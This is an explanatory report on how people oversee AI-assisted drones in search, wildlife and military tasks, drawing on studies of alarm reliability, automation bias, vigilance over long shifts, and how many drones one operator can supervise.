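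If the explanation is right, showing the boxes makes a reviewer more likely to miss the same people the model misses. The experiment didn't test having reviewers search first and see the boxes afterwards. That would preserve what they could find by themselves, but it would give up the time saved.

These results apply to familiar conditions. The flights were new, but the model had trained on HERIDAL, which shows the same kind of Mediterranean landscape.

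### Counting caribou

Wildlife counts allow a cleaner comparison of people's errors with a model's. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of large mammals* (Lenzi, Barnas and colleagues, 2023) compared a model with five people who had no experience of caribou, and used a sixth, experienced observer's count as the truth. The pictures showed a herd in Manitoba and were taken from 75 and 120 metres on a single day, then stitched into four large mosaics.

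The paper's overall figures suggest that the model was less accurate than the five observers on three of the four mosaics, although the paper concludes that the model was generally more effective. Accuracy here is correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. The model scored 88%, 80%, 75% and 76%, and the observers averaged 81%, 84%, 83% and 84%. The model's totals were 8% to 64% too high, while the observers' average totals were 4% to 9% too high.

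In all, the model counted 42 rocks, tree trunks and other objects as caribou. The observers never made this mistake, although they missed some animals and confused adults with calves. A person reviewing the model's detections could therefore probably remove the 42 quite easily. That would reduce the model's combined count from 503 to 461, and its excess over the experienced observer's count of 403 from 25% to 14%. This is only a calculation, because the study didn't test having a person review the model's detections.

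The test conditions were also about as familiar as possible. The researchers cut the mosaics into slightly overlapping tiles and randomly assigned the tiles to training or testing, so both sets showed the same herd on the same day.

Using one person's count as the truth is another weakness. Converse, Lippitt and colleagues (2025) warn in *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery* that even skilled observers can disagree about aerial images of complicated terrain. They instead compare each observer with a consensus of several. In the caribou study, if the experienced observer overlooked a calf, anyone who found it would have been marked wrong.

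### Approving or vetoing four drones' decisions

People in the search experiment had unlimited time for each photograph. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to live oversight. Its 41 participants each supervised four simulated drones in five-minute military missions. The drones looked for soldiers, and the participant and the software had to label each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. The participant then chose a route free of enemies for a convoy.

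Each participant flew one mission at each of four levels of autonomy, in varying order. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, with higher scores meaning more effort.

| Level | Who labelled the targets | Targets correct | Wrong route chosen | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant | 84.3% | 4 of 41 | 61.2 |
| Advice | The participant, after seeing a suggestion | 85.0% | 0 of 41 | 60.8 |
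| Consent | The software, once the participant had confirmed or changed its label | 89.1% | 1 of 41 | 54.0 |
| Veto | The software, though the participant could change the label later | 88.5% | 2 of 41 | 52.6 |

The consent level (human in the loop) and the veto level (human on the loop) both gave significantly better accuracy and lower workload than the manual and advice levels. Accuracy was about five percentage points higher with consent than with manual control, or roughly one more correct target per mission.

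Consent and veto had almost the same accuracy, but participants supervised the software less closely under veto. They left a larger share of its wrong labels uncorrected at each higher level of autonomy, with the largest share under veto. Under veto, they also found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed than at any other level. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent for identifying targets. The route choices also support consent, but the difference between one wrong choice and two is too small to mean much.

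This experiment compared ways of combining a person and software. It did not test software working alone, or a person working alone, since the drones found targets for the participant even at the manual level.

The software's built-in errors allow a rough estimate of how accurate it would have been alone. In each mission, it missed 2 of 26 targets and mislabelled 2 of the 24 it found. It therefore got 22 right, which is 85% of all the targets or 92% of those it found. It is unclear which total the paper's accuracy figures use. If they use all the targets, the participants improved on the software by about four points under consent, but if they use only the targets the software found, the participants made the result slightly worse.

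Conditions didn't change during the experiment. The software's reliability stayed at about 92%, above the roughly 70% that researchers often treat as the minimum for useful automation. Participants also knew to expect errors about one time in ten, whereas an operator whose drone flies into fog doesn't know how often to expect them.

### When the weather changes

A comparison of soldiers with Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, comes closer to testing unfamiliar conditions. According to The Kyiv Independent, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy is about 60%, or 30% in snow. Katrina Manson, who reported on Maven for Bloomberg, told Tech Policy Press that she visited the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and saw an unclassified demonstration. The reporting therefore had some first-hand basis, but neither account describes how the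 test was run or how many pictures it used.

More importantly, the figures don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow, or the accuracy of soldiers and Maven together in any weather. If soldiers are nearly as accurate in snow as in clear weather, they are much more accurate than Maven in snow, and combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis tended to beat both people and AI when the people were more accurate than the AI. But snow also hides tanks from soldiers, and no published figure measures how much their accuracy drops.

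How much a soldier can help also depends on the kind of error behind the 30% figure. A soldier who checks Maven's detections can correct most of the labels if Maven finds the tanks but calls them trucks, but won't catch tanks that Maven failed to mark at all.

The same reasoning gives a rough minimum recall for a search model. Participants in the Croatian experiment found 66% of people without help. If a reviewer looks only at alerts and wrongly rejects 5% of the true detections, the model needs a recall of at least 66 ÷ 0.95, or about 69%, to match that result. If the reviewer misses a fifth of them, as those participants did, the model needs about 83%.

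Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured one detector's recall on HERIDAL at 77% in clear photographs, 65% in simulated glare and 41% in smoke. If a reviewer rejected 5% of the true detections, recall would fall to about 73%, 62% and 39%. Checking alerts might therefore find more people than an unaided search on a clear day, but fewer in smoke. This is only an illustration, because the studies used different pictures and models, and unaided searchers would also find fewer people in smoke. A rescue service could test this for its own model by having some people search smoky pictures unaided while others check only the alerts.

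No such trial is necessary for photographs as dark as dim dusk. The detectors' recall on them was zero at every confidence threshold, so a service would gain nothing from its model even if it were willing to sort through thousands of low-confidence detections.

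## How do faulty alerts and long shifts affect the operator's judgement?

A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of true detections at the start of a search may reject many more after an hour of false alarms. Experience with a system's alerts changes how quickly people respond to the next one, and a long shift makes it harder to pay attention.

### Trusting silence and acting on alerts

Alarm researchers, following Meyer (2001), distinguish two kinds of dependence on an alerting system. Reliance is trusting the system when it is silent, and compliance is acting on it when it sounds. Suppose an operator on a river search has to watch the drone's video, update a map and talk to the boat crew. An operator with high reliance looks at the video only after an alert, which leaves more time for the map and the crew. An operator with high compliance stops other tasks to check the video as soon as an alert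 sounds.

Misses reduce the operator's reliance on the system when it is silent. If the operator finds out that the drone flew past a swimmer without an alert, they can no longer assume that silence means the water is empty. They start checking the video themselves, which takes attention away from their other work. They have no new reason to doubt the alerts, because a system that misses people can still be right whenever it gives an alert.

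False alarms mainly damage compliance. After ten alerts that turn out to be floating logs, the operator may finish a conversation before looking at the eleventh picture, or never look at it. This is called the "cry wolf" effect. The confidence threshold trades misses against false alarms, so the engineers who choose it also influence which kind of trust will suffer. They usually set it low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

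Ignoring an alert is sometimes sensible. Suppose that leaving a victim behind means a loss of 1,000 and checking an alert means a loss of 5. If one alert in 13 is real, ignoring an alert has an expected loss of about 77 (1,000 ÷ 13). That is more than the loss from checking, so the operator should check every alert, even if that is tedious. If the alerts were for a minor fault with a loss of 20, ignoring one would have an expected loss of only about 1.5, and the operator should keep working.

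### Student pilots with faulty alerts

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested these ideas on 39 student pilots at the University of Illinois. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and answered questions about them, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, the pilot also looked for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges showing the aircraft's condition.

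Ten times during the mission, a gauge went out of range for 30 seconds. Some of these failures happened while the pilot was just flying (low workload), and others while inspecting a target with the camera (high workload).

One group of pilots had no alerts, and another heard an alert for every failure. The other two groups had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these systems gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake to expect.

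| Measure | Workload | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | High | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond | High | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges | High | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Time to respond | Low | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share of time looking at the gauges | Low | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
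| Camouflaged targets found | Low | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

At low workload, every group detected every failure, and even faulty alerts made pilots respond faster. At high workload, pilots with faulty alerts detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alerts.

Busy pilots in the false-alarm group were slow to check the gauges after an alert, even though most of their alerts were correct. Nine of the ten failures set off an alert, and only three of the 12 alerts were false. These pilots took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two groups with alerts. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots then spent about 7 seconds longer than the perfect-alert group checking the gauges before they responded. That estimate is rough, because the averages in the table can't all describe the same failures. According to the table, pilots without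 alerts first looked at the gauges after 19 seconds but responded after 11.5.

Pilots whose alerts were prone to misses still complied with them, looking promptly when one sounded, but they relied on the system less. While it was silent, they spent more time looking at the gauges and less time looking at the camera picture than pilots who had no alerts. They also found fewer of the camouflaged targets, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.10). The extra checking didn't make up for the misses at high workload, probably because a pilot busy with the camera had little attention to spare for the gauges.

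Judging by the reported statistics, these percentages appear to come from only about 30 pilots, with seven or eight in each group and at most ten failures per pilot across both levels of workload. The gap between 42% and 58% had a p-value of 0.04, apparently from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. It would have fallen just short of significance on the usual two-sided test. The difference in response times between these two groups was much clearer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that faulty alerts can harm a busy operator's performance better than it supports the claim that false alarms lead to more undetected failures than misses do.

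### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports similar results from two other drone simulations at Illinois, with 32 and 24 participants. People with unreliable alerts did worse at detecting system failures when the alerts were prone to false alarms, and worse at their other tasks when the alerts were prone to misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it doesn't) are relatively independent.

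*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) cast doubt on that independence with a laboratory experiment in which the aids made many more errors. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and another missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms, so each was right in 60% of trials.

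As expected, misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure.

But false alarms also reduced reliance. Because the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet even when there was no alert, they tracked the target less accurately than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm may lower a person's trust in the whole system because it is so obvious, while a miss may go unnoticed. The frequent interruptions could also have disrupted the tracking, or students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more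 quickly.

In a different task, more false alarms seemed to help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while an alert warned them about aircraft on a collision course. In both experiments, the basic on–off alert was right for about 75% of 80 aircraft. It gave 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they steered better and judged the collision risks more accurately.

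Roughly a quarter of the alerts were false both here and in the drone simulation, so the share of false alarms doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that waiting can help when two aircraft are converging, because their paths become clearer as they get closer, but it doesn't make a failed gauge easier to read. With a possible swimmer, waiting a few seconds might give the drone a better picture, but the current may carry the person out of view.

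Another difference, more important for real searches, is that participants in the drone simulation and the gauge experiment found out about their misses. The simulation screen flashed red when a pilot failed to notice a problem within 30 seconds, and students in the gauge experiment got feedback after every trial. During a river search, nobody tells the operator that the drone has just flown past someone. Because the operator sees every false alarm but almost none of the misses, they may trust the alerts too little and also be too quick to assume that no alert means nobody is there.

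### Is 70% reliability enough?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon drew on 20 studies and estimated that an automated aid has no net benefit when it is about 70% reliable. Below that level, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it.

The figure is approximate. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same review and an earlier study, put the threshold at around 75%. They also note that people may keep relying on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it. The threshold therefore reflects how people use an aid as well as how accurate the aid is. Someone who could ignore all bad advice without losing any time or attention would never do worse with an aid than without one.

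The 70% figure can't serve as a pass mark for drones in general, partly because a single reliability score treats false alarms and misses as equal. The score also depends heavily on how often there is something to find. Suppose that ten of 1,000 pictures contain a person. Software that never raises an alert is right about 990 pictures, so it is 99% reliable even though it finds no one. Software that flags nine of the ten pictures with people, but also 400 empty ones, is right about 599, or 60%. At 25 seconds a picture, a reviewer could check its 409 alerts in just under three hours, compared with almost seven hours for the full set. A search team might reasonably choose this software despite its lower score.

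In the Illinois simulation, the alerts rated at 60% halved response times when pilots had little else to do, but did harm when pilots were busy. An aid's value also depends on how well people perform without it. Unaided pilots detected 92% of failures even at high workload, which left little room for improvement. If they had detected only 30%, even the alerts prone to false alarms might have helped.

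A fire service would learn more from its own trial at a realistic workload, but the estimate is still a useful warning that alerts may do harm.

### Two hours with four drones

Most of these experiments were short, but a search or surveillance mission can last for hours. A team at the University of Central Florida that included researchers from the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a two-hour simulation with 131 psychology students. After about an hour of training, each student supervised four drones that flew their routes automatically. The researchers deliberately kept the workload low, at about two tasks a minute.

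The students mainly had to confirm or change the software's answers about two kinds of picture. In the easier task, they counted green diamonds among other green symbols. In the harder one, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software's advice was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

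On the tank task, the group with the less reliable advice maintained its accuracy for about 45 minutes. Its accuracy then declined over the next hour, falling to about two standard deviations below its starting level in the seventh 15-minute period, before returning to the starting level in the final 15 minutes. The group with the more reliable advice dropped by about one standard deviation at most and also recovered. Performance on the counting task did not decline steadily in this way.

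A decline in accuracy during a long watch is called a vigilance decrement. In standard laboratory tasks, most of the decline happens in the first 20 to 30 minutes, so it came unusually late here. The recovery at the end suggests that the students hadn't simply run out of mental capacity. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may have encouraged them to try harder. A real operator who doesn't know when a search will end may not recover in the same way.

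The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. Students saw only seven to nine pictures of each kind in a 15-minute period, so a few difficult ones could have lowered the average. Accuracy on the counting task dropped in the second and fourth periods in both groups and then recovered, which probably reflects differences in the pictures' difficulty more than fatigue.

On the tank task, students' dependence on the advice, measured as the share of answers they confirmed, declined over time, especially when the advice was less reliable. The researchers had expected it to rise as people got tired, since accepting advice takes less effort than checking it. At the start, students confirmed more answers than the software's accuracy justified, and by the end they confirmed too few.

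The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice was an extra task that tired students dropped. This would have been a poor way to save effort, particularly for the group whose advice was right 86.7% of the time. Students may also have gradually learned from experience how often the advice was wrong and then overcorrected. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it can't test the 70% estimate because no group worked without advice.

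### Boredom during quiet missions

Long military drone missions are often monotonous, and researchers including Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) have linked this monotony to boredom and distraction. The Illinois simulation involved nearly the opposite problem, because its pilots were too busy to watch the gauges. A bored operator has time to watch them but may pay attention to something else. Taking tasks away from an operator can therefore prevent overload but cause boredom.

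The Florida results fit this concern. Students' energy and motivation fell sharply over the two hours, but they didn't become more distressed, and they rated the workload well below the middle of the scale. After the first 45 minutes, they also let more pictures time out without an answer. Psychologists call this state passive fatigue, which also occurs in people who supervise automated cars.

Operators may stay alert longer if they have something to do. In an earlier drone simulation, Gunn and colleagues (2005) found that detection of threat warnings declined within about half an hour. The decline disappeared when Parsons, Warm and colleagues (2007) let participants click the mouse to destroy each threat they detected. On a search, an operator who steers the drone back for a second look may similarly stay more alert than one who only clicks "yes" or "no". However, this is an inference from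 a combat simulation, and extra work would make an operator less alert if they already had too many drones to watch.

Limiting the length of a watch seems a safer precaution than choosing operators by personality. In the Florida simulation, students' personality scores were related to how they felt afterwards but did not predict how accurately they worked. The experiment doesn't show exactly how long a watch should be, because the timing of the decline differed with the task and the quality of the advice.

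### Automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and an error of commission occurs when a person follows a wrong instruction. These correspond to too much reliance and too much compliance. An operator who reports a river clear because the drone found nobody may be making an error of omission, while one who sends the boat to a log the drone flagged, despite a clear picture of it, makes an error of commission.

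The same report gives an example of how people can become careless when a system has a good record. In 2016, Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's driver-assistance system. It worked almost perfectly, so he stopped watching the road. He wrote in an email that he got so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

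People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People also changed their answers slightly more often when the pictures were harder or the AI had supposedly been tested extensively, and slightly less often when they had done well during practice.

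The pattern is plausible, and the sample is far larger than in any of the drone simulations. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds without time pressure, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is willing to take a machine's advice than of who takes it despite clear evidence that it is wrong.

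### Experiments with cadets and aviators

Training might make people better judges of a machine's advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, compared with 23% for civilians. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Civilians changed their answers about as often under either description of the testing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and have better calibrated trust, and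 suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed less advice. The civilians also took part in 2022, before AI tools became so common. The adviser's supposed testing had no bearing on whether its recommendation was right, so considering that testing was sensible but couldn't help anyone spot a mistake. The cadets were also still students, and few if any had probably overseen a drone.

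Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied a more experienced group of 17 US Army aviators, who had an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, handling four tasks at once, such as tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in half of the trials and 90% in the other half.

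The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, and how much they said they trusted it did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores but not with lower perceived workload, perhaps because the aviators kept checking what it did.

This is a good reason not to judge an operator's trust from a questionnaire, but it is weak evidence that trained people ignore reliability. A sample of 17 could easily hide a moderate difference, and five minutes gives people little time to learn how often a system fails. The aviators were also deciding whether to switch automation on, not whether to believe an alert. Neither this experiment nor the one with cadets used a drone simulator, so it is still unclear how experienced drone operators respond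 to faulty alerts over a full shift.

### Too much trust, or too little

People tend to trust a system too much when it has been right for a long time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better detector can therefore be more dangerous on the rare occasions when it fails. If a detector works well all morning and the drone enters fog at noon, the operator will still judge the detector by the morning's results.

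In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If drone operators behave the same way, they will look least carefully at the confident errors a drone makes in unfamiliar conditions.

Yet the participants in that experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this more to the participants' overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI. The same person may put less effort into a case because the AI's prediction looks certain and still give that prediction too little weight. Other laboratory work has found the same reluctance to use good advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an aid that, by a standard calculation, would be right about 93% of the time if its errors were evenly balanced.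 People benefited from the aid much less than they could have, and they combined their judgements with it less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs with each other.

People can die when operators reject a correct automated answer, as well as when they accept a wrong one. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem in two 2003 accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice was to favour the automated settings.

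Telling operators to trust the drone more, or less, would therefore help in some cases and do harm in others. An operator searching a river might need to take alerts more seriously after several false ones caused by floating logs, and to be more wary when the drone raises no alerts at dusk. Operators won't learn the second habit from experience alone, because they rarely find out when the drone has missed someone. A fire service could teach it by placing volunteers or dummies along the river during training, in good and poor light, and then showing operators which ones the drone missed.

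## How many drones can one person oversee?

Each extra drone covers more of the river but leaves the operator less attention for the others. How many drones one person can handle depends mainly on how long each can fly without help and how long the help takes. It also depends on whether the drones need help at different times, as the simplest estimate assumes.

### A simple estimate

Researchers who study the control of several robots work with three times. Neglect time, NT, is how long the operator can leave a drone alone. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator needs to help it. Waiting time, WT, is how long the drone waits for that help to begin. The estimated number of drones per operator is

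N = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose a search drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. During those 120 seconds, the operator has time to help 120 ÷ 20 = 6 other drones, so the estimate is seven drones in total. If each drone also waits 20 seconds, the estimate falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4.

The formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time. This makes sense if the operator spends those 20 seconds finding the drone on the map and remembering what it was doing. But if the drone waits because the operator is helping another one, the formula underestimates throughput.

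The estimate also changes with the conditions. If fog cuts the time a drone can fly alone to 40 seconds, and blurred pictures raise the time needed to help it to 30 seconds, the formula gives 40 ÷ 30 + 1, or about 2.3 drones per operator. A fire service that assigned seven drones to each operator based on a clear-day trial would then have given each of them five too many.

### When several drones ask at once

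In this example, one operator can oversee seven drones only if no two need help at the same time. Each drone operates alone for 120 seconds and then needs help for 20, so its cycle lasts 140 seconds. Seven drones need 140 seconds of help per cycle, which takes up all of the operator's time, so a drone that needs help early has to wait.

In practice, queries come at irregular intervals. In a standard queueing model, both times vary randomly around the same averages. With seven drones, almost three quarters of queries would arrive while the operator was busy, and a drone would wait 32 seconds on average before help began. With four drones, about 41% of queries would arrive while the operator was busy, and the average wait would be 11 seconds.

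Even this is optimistic, because the model assumes that drones run into trouble independently. Drones on the same search usually run the same recognition model and fly in the same weather. If seven of them enter a fog bank together and all need help, the last one waits two minutes before the operator looks at its picture. At 10 metres per second, it could fly 1.2 kilometres in that time.

An operator's average workload is a poor measure of the risk that several drones will need help at once. Someone might have almost nothing to do all afternoon and then get seven queries in ten seconds. Each query in a queue also delays the ones behind it, so drones should send only their most serious queries when the operator is busy.

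### How long one intervention takes

A correction has five steps. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and then the drone has to carry it out. The times in this table are illustrative except for the 16 seconds, which is how long busy student pilots in the Illinois drone simulation took to look at their gauges when their alerts were prone to false alarms.

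| Step | Operator watching this drone | Operator busy with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 s | 16 s |
| Understand | 5 s | 10 s |
| Decide | 3 s | 3 s |
| Send | 1 s | 1 s |
| Take effect | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 15 s | 34 s |

Understanding takes the busy operator longer because they have to work out where the drone is and what it was trying to do.

The operator can prevent harm only if the total is shorter than the time left before it happens. If the drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a power line 250 metres away, it will hit the line in 25 seconds. The attentive operator can prevent the crash with ten seconds to spare, but the busy operator's command would take effect nine seconds too late.

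An earlier warning gives the operator more time, but drones waiting in a queue can use up that time. In the obstacle-avoidance simulations by Khatiri and colleagues, the first alarm came on average 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle. In the queueing example with seven drones, a drone would wait 32 seconds on average. Adding the attentive operator's 15 seconds brings the total to 47 seconds, about as long as the warning.

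Some problems develop too quickly for an operator to help. A drone two seconds from hitting a branch has to avoid it by itself, even if the operator is overseeing only one drone. People can help with problems that develop over a minute or more, such as a draining battery or an uncertain sighting.

### If no answer comes

A drone should be able to stay safe even if the operator doesn't answer. Before it asks, it can work out the latest moment at which it could still avoid harm by itself. In the power line example, if it needs four seconds to stop, it can wait 21 seconds for an answer and must then stop. It would be better to slow down as soon as it asks, because at 5 metres per second it would have 50 seconds before reaching the line, which is enough time for even the busy operator to answer.

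This software has to run on the aircraft, because a broken radio link is one reason a drone may get no answer. Bobby Healy, chief executive of the drone delivery company Manna, says in KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026) that nothing related to safety should rely on a network, "because networks can never be reliable".

The right fallback depends on the aircraft and the place. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so it might circle instead. Landing is usually safe over a field but not over a motorway.

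After a possible sighting, the drone can keep the target in view, save the pictures and resend the query at a higher priority. It should not record a missing answer as a "yes". If a drone goes ahead whenever nobody replies in time, the operator has moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, possibly without anyone having decided to make that change. If the purpose of asking is to get a person's consent, the default must therefore be "no" for any irreversible action, such as firing a weapon.

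Late answers can be dangerous too. Suppose a drone sends a picture of a landing spot and the operator approves it 40 seconds later, after a child has run onto the spot. The drone should check that the scene still matches the picture, or let the approval expire.

### ASSURE's models of one supervisor

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a large project, known as A26, on how many drones one person can supervise. The results are in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) from ASSURE, a research alliance that studies drones for the FAA. The A26 team came from Oregon State, Drexel and Kansas State universities.

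The team planned a simulation with human participants but dropped it in September 2021 to expand its computer models, partly because no suitable system was available for the trials. The project therefore predicts supervisors' workload but doesn't measure their performance.

In the first model, a supervisor in a control room watches up to 100 delivery drones, each flying its own route and handling most problems by itself. The model covers only the flight to the customer and back, not take-off, landing or delivery. The researchers varied the number of drones, how many took off together, and the length of shifts and breaks. They ran 8,875 trials in which nothing went wrong.

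The number of drones and the number launched together often had the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small or negligible. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference.

Both results partly reflect the design of the model. The modelling software, which the US Army developed, normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this was unrealistic and used a logarithmic function based on how people search a display. With such a function, the hundredth drone adds about a tenth as much work as the tenth. The simulated supervisor's performance also didn't decline over time, so the model could show little effect from long shifts. Real people's performance does decline, as the students' did on the harder task in the two-hour Florida simulation.

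Another 11,700 trials included a lost radio link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace. Workload rose only slightly when the supervisor could pass the affected drones to a colleague who handled only unexpected events. It rose more when the supervisor had to handle a lost link or a collision while watching the other drones. An airspace emergency reduced workload overall, because the supervisor grounded some drones and had fewer left to watch.

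This suggests that an agency should decide who takes over a drone in trouble before it decides how many drones each person oversees. But drones in trouble then queue for the colleague who takes them over, and the researchers didn't model that colleague's workload.

Industry experts told the team to expect an unexpected event about once a week for each drone, most of which the drone would handle itself. Even if every event took a supervisor five minutes, the capacity formula would give about 2,000 drones per person (604,800 seconds ÷ 300 + 1). Nobody in the project proposed a number close to that. With events this rare, the limit is more likely to come from a storm that affects a hundred drones within minutes, or from a supervisor who has stopped paying attention because so little happens. The models didn't include simultaneous events, which are probably the most dangerous case.

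The other task was lighting fires along a ridge in response to a wildfire. The supervisor directs up to 11 drones, some of which drop small spheres that start fires while others watch the area. The supervisor has nearly twice as many different tasks as in the delivery model and has to talk to other crew members. Even with four drones, the modelled workload was very high and often counted as overload. The researchers think this is an overestimate, based on their field experience.

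A26 gives good reason to expect that the number of drones one person can oversee depends on the task, even when the operator and the software are equally good. It doesn't establish that one person can safely supervise 100 delivery drones, or that four drones are too many for lighting fires.

### Experiments with people

The A26 team also reviewed about 100 papers on the control of several vehicles. Most were simulator experiments in which people controlled two to twenty vehicles. None was a field study of the kinds of missions companies plan to fly. Most participants had no drone licence or flying experience. Very few studies measured safety directly, for instance by counting collisions or lost drones.

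Every participant in the five-minute missions run by Rebensky and colleagues and in the two-hour Florida simulation had four drones, so neither study can show how performance changes with the number of drones. A more useful experiment would give the same operators two, four and eight drones in different sessions, with some problems occurring at the same time. The researchers would count how many problems the operators dealt with before harm occurred. Many of the reviewed studies asked participants how busy they felt, which is a poor substitute because a person can feel relaxed while missing problems.

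### Watching a drone's health and judging its pictures

Many of the high ratios that companies announce come from work in which the operator rarely has to interpret an image. For example, Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, says that its drones plan their own routes, check their own condition and report problems, and that individual flights need no human interaction. DroneDJ's *Wing offers a peek of its drone delivery remote command centers* (2022) reports that the pilots watch the weather, nearby air traffic and the health of the whole system, respond to alerts, and check that drones have landed properly on their charging pads.

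This work suits automation. Software can check the battery voltages of a hundred drones against a limit at once, so the operator needs to look only at the few that are out of range.

The workload is much harder to estimate when an operator has to judge pictures of possible victims in a river. At 25 seconds a picture, an operator can judge 144 an hour. If each search drone sends one picture every five minutes, 12 drones take up all of the operator's time. In tests by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, simulated glare raised one detector's false alarms about twentyfold. With the same increase here, each drone would send a picture every 15 seconds, and one person could not judge all the pictures from even a single drone.

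A rescue service therefore shouldn't copy a delivery company's ratio. It could have one person monitor the health of all its drones and as many others as it needs to judge the pictures. In glare, it would need more people to judge the pictures but still only one to monitor things like batteries.

### Civil practice in the United States

The basic American rule is one drone per person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* forbids anyone to act as remote pilot or visual observer for more than one small drone at the same time. The FAA can waive this, and its waivers differ a great deal:

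| Organisation | Work | Maximum drones per pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Percepto | Inspection | 30 |
| Matternet | Delivery | 20 |
| Sunflower Labs | Security | 6 |
| Las Vegas police | Police calls | 4 |

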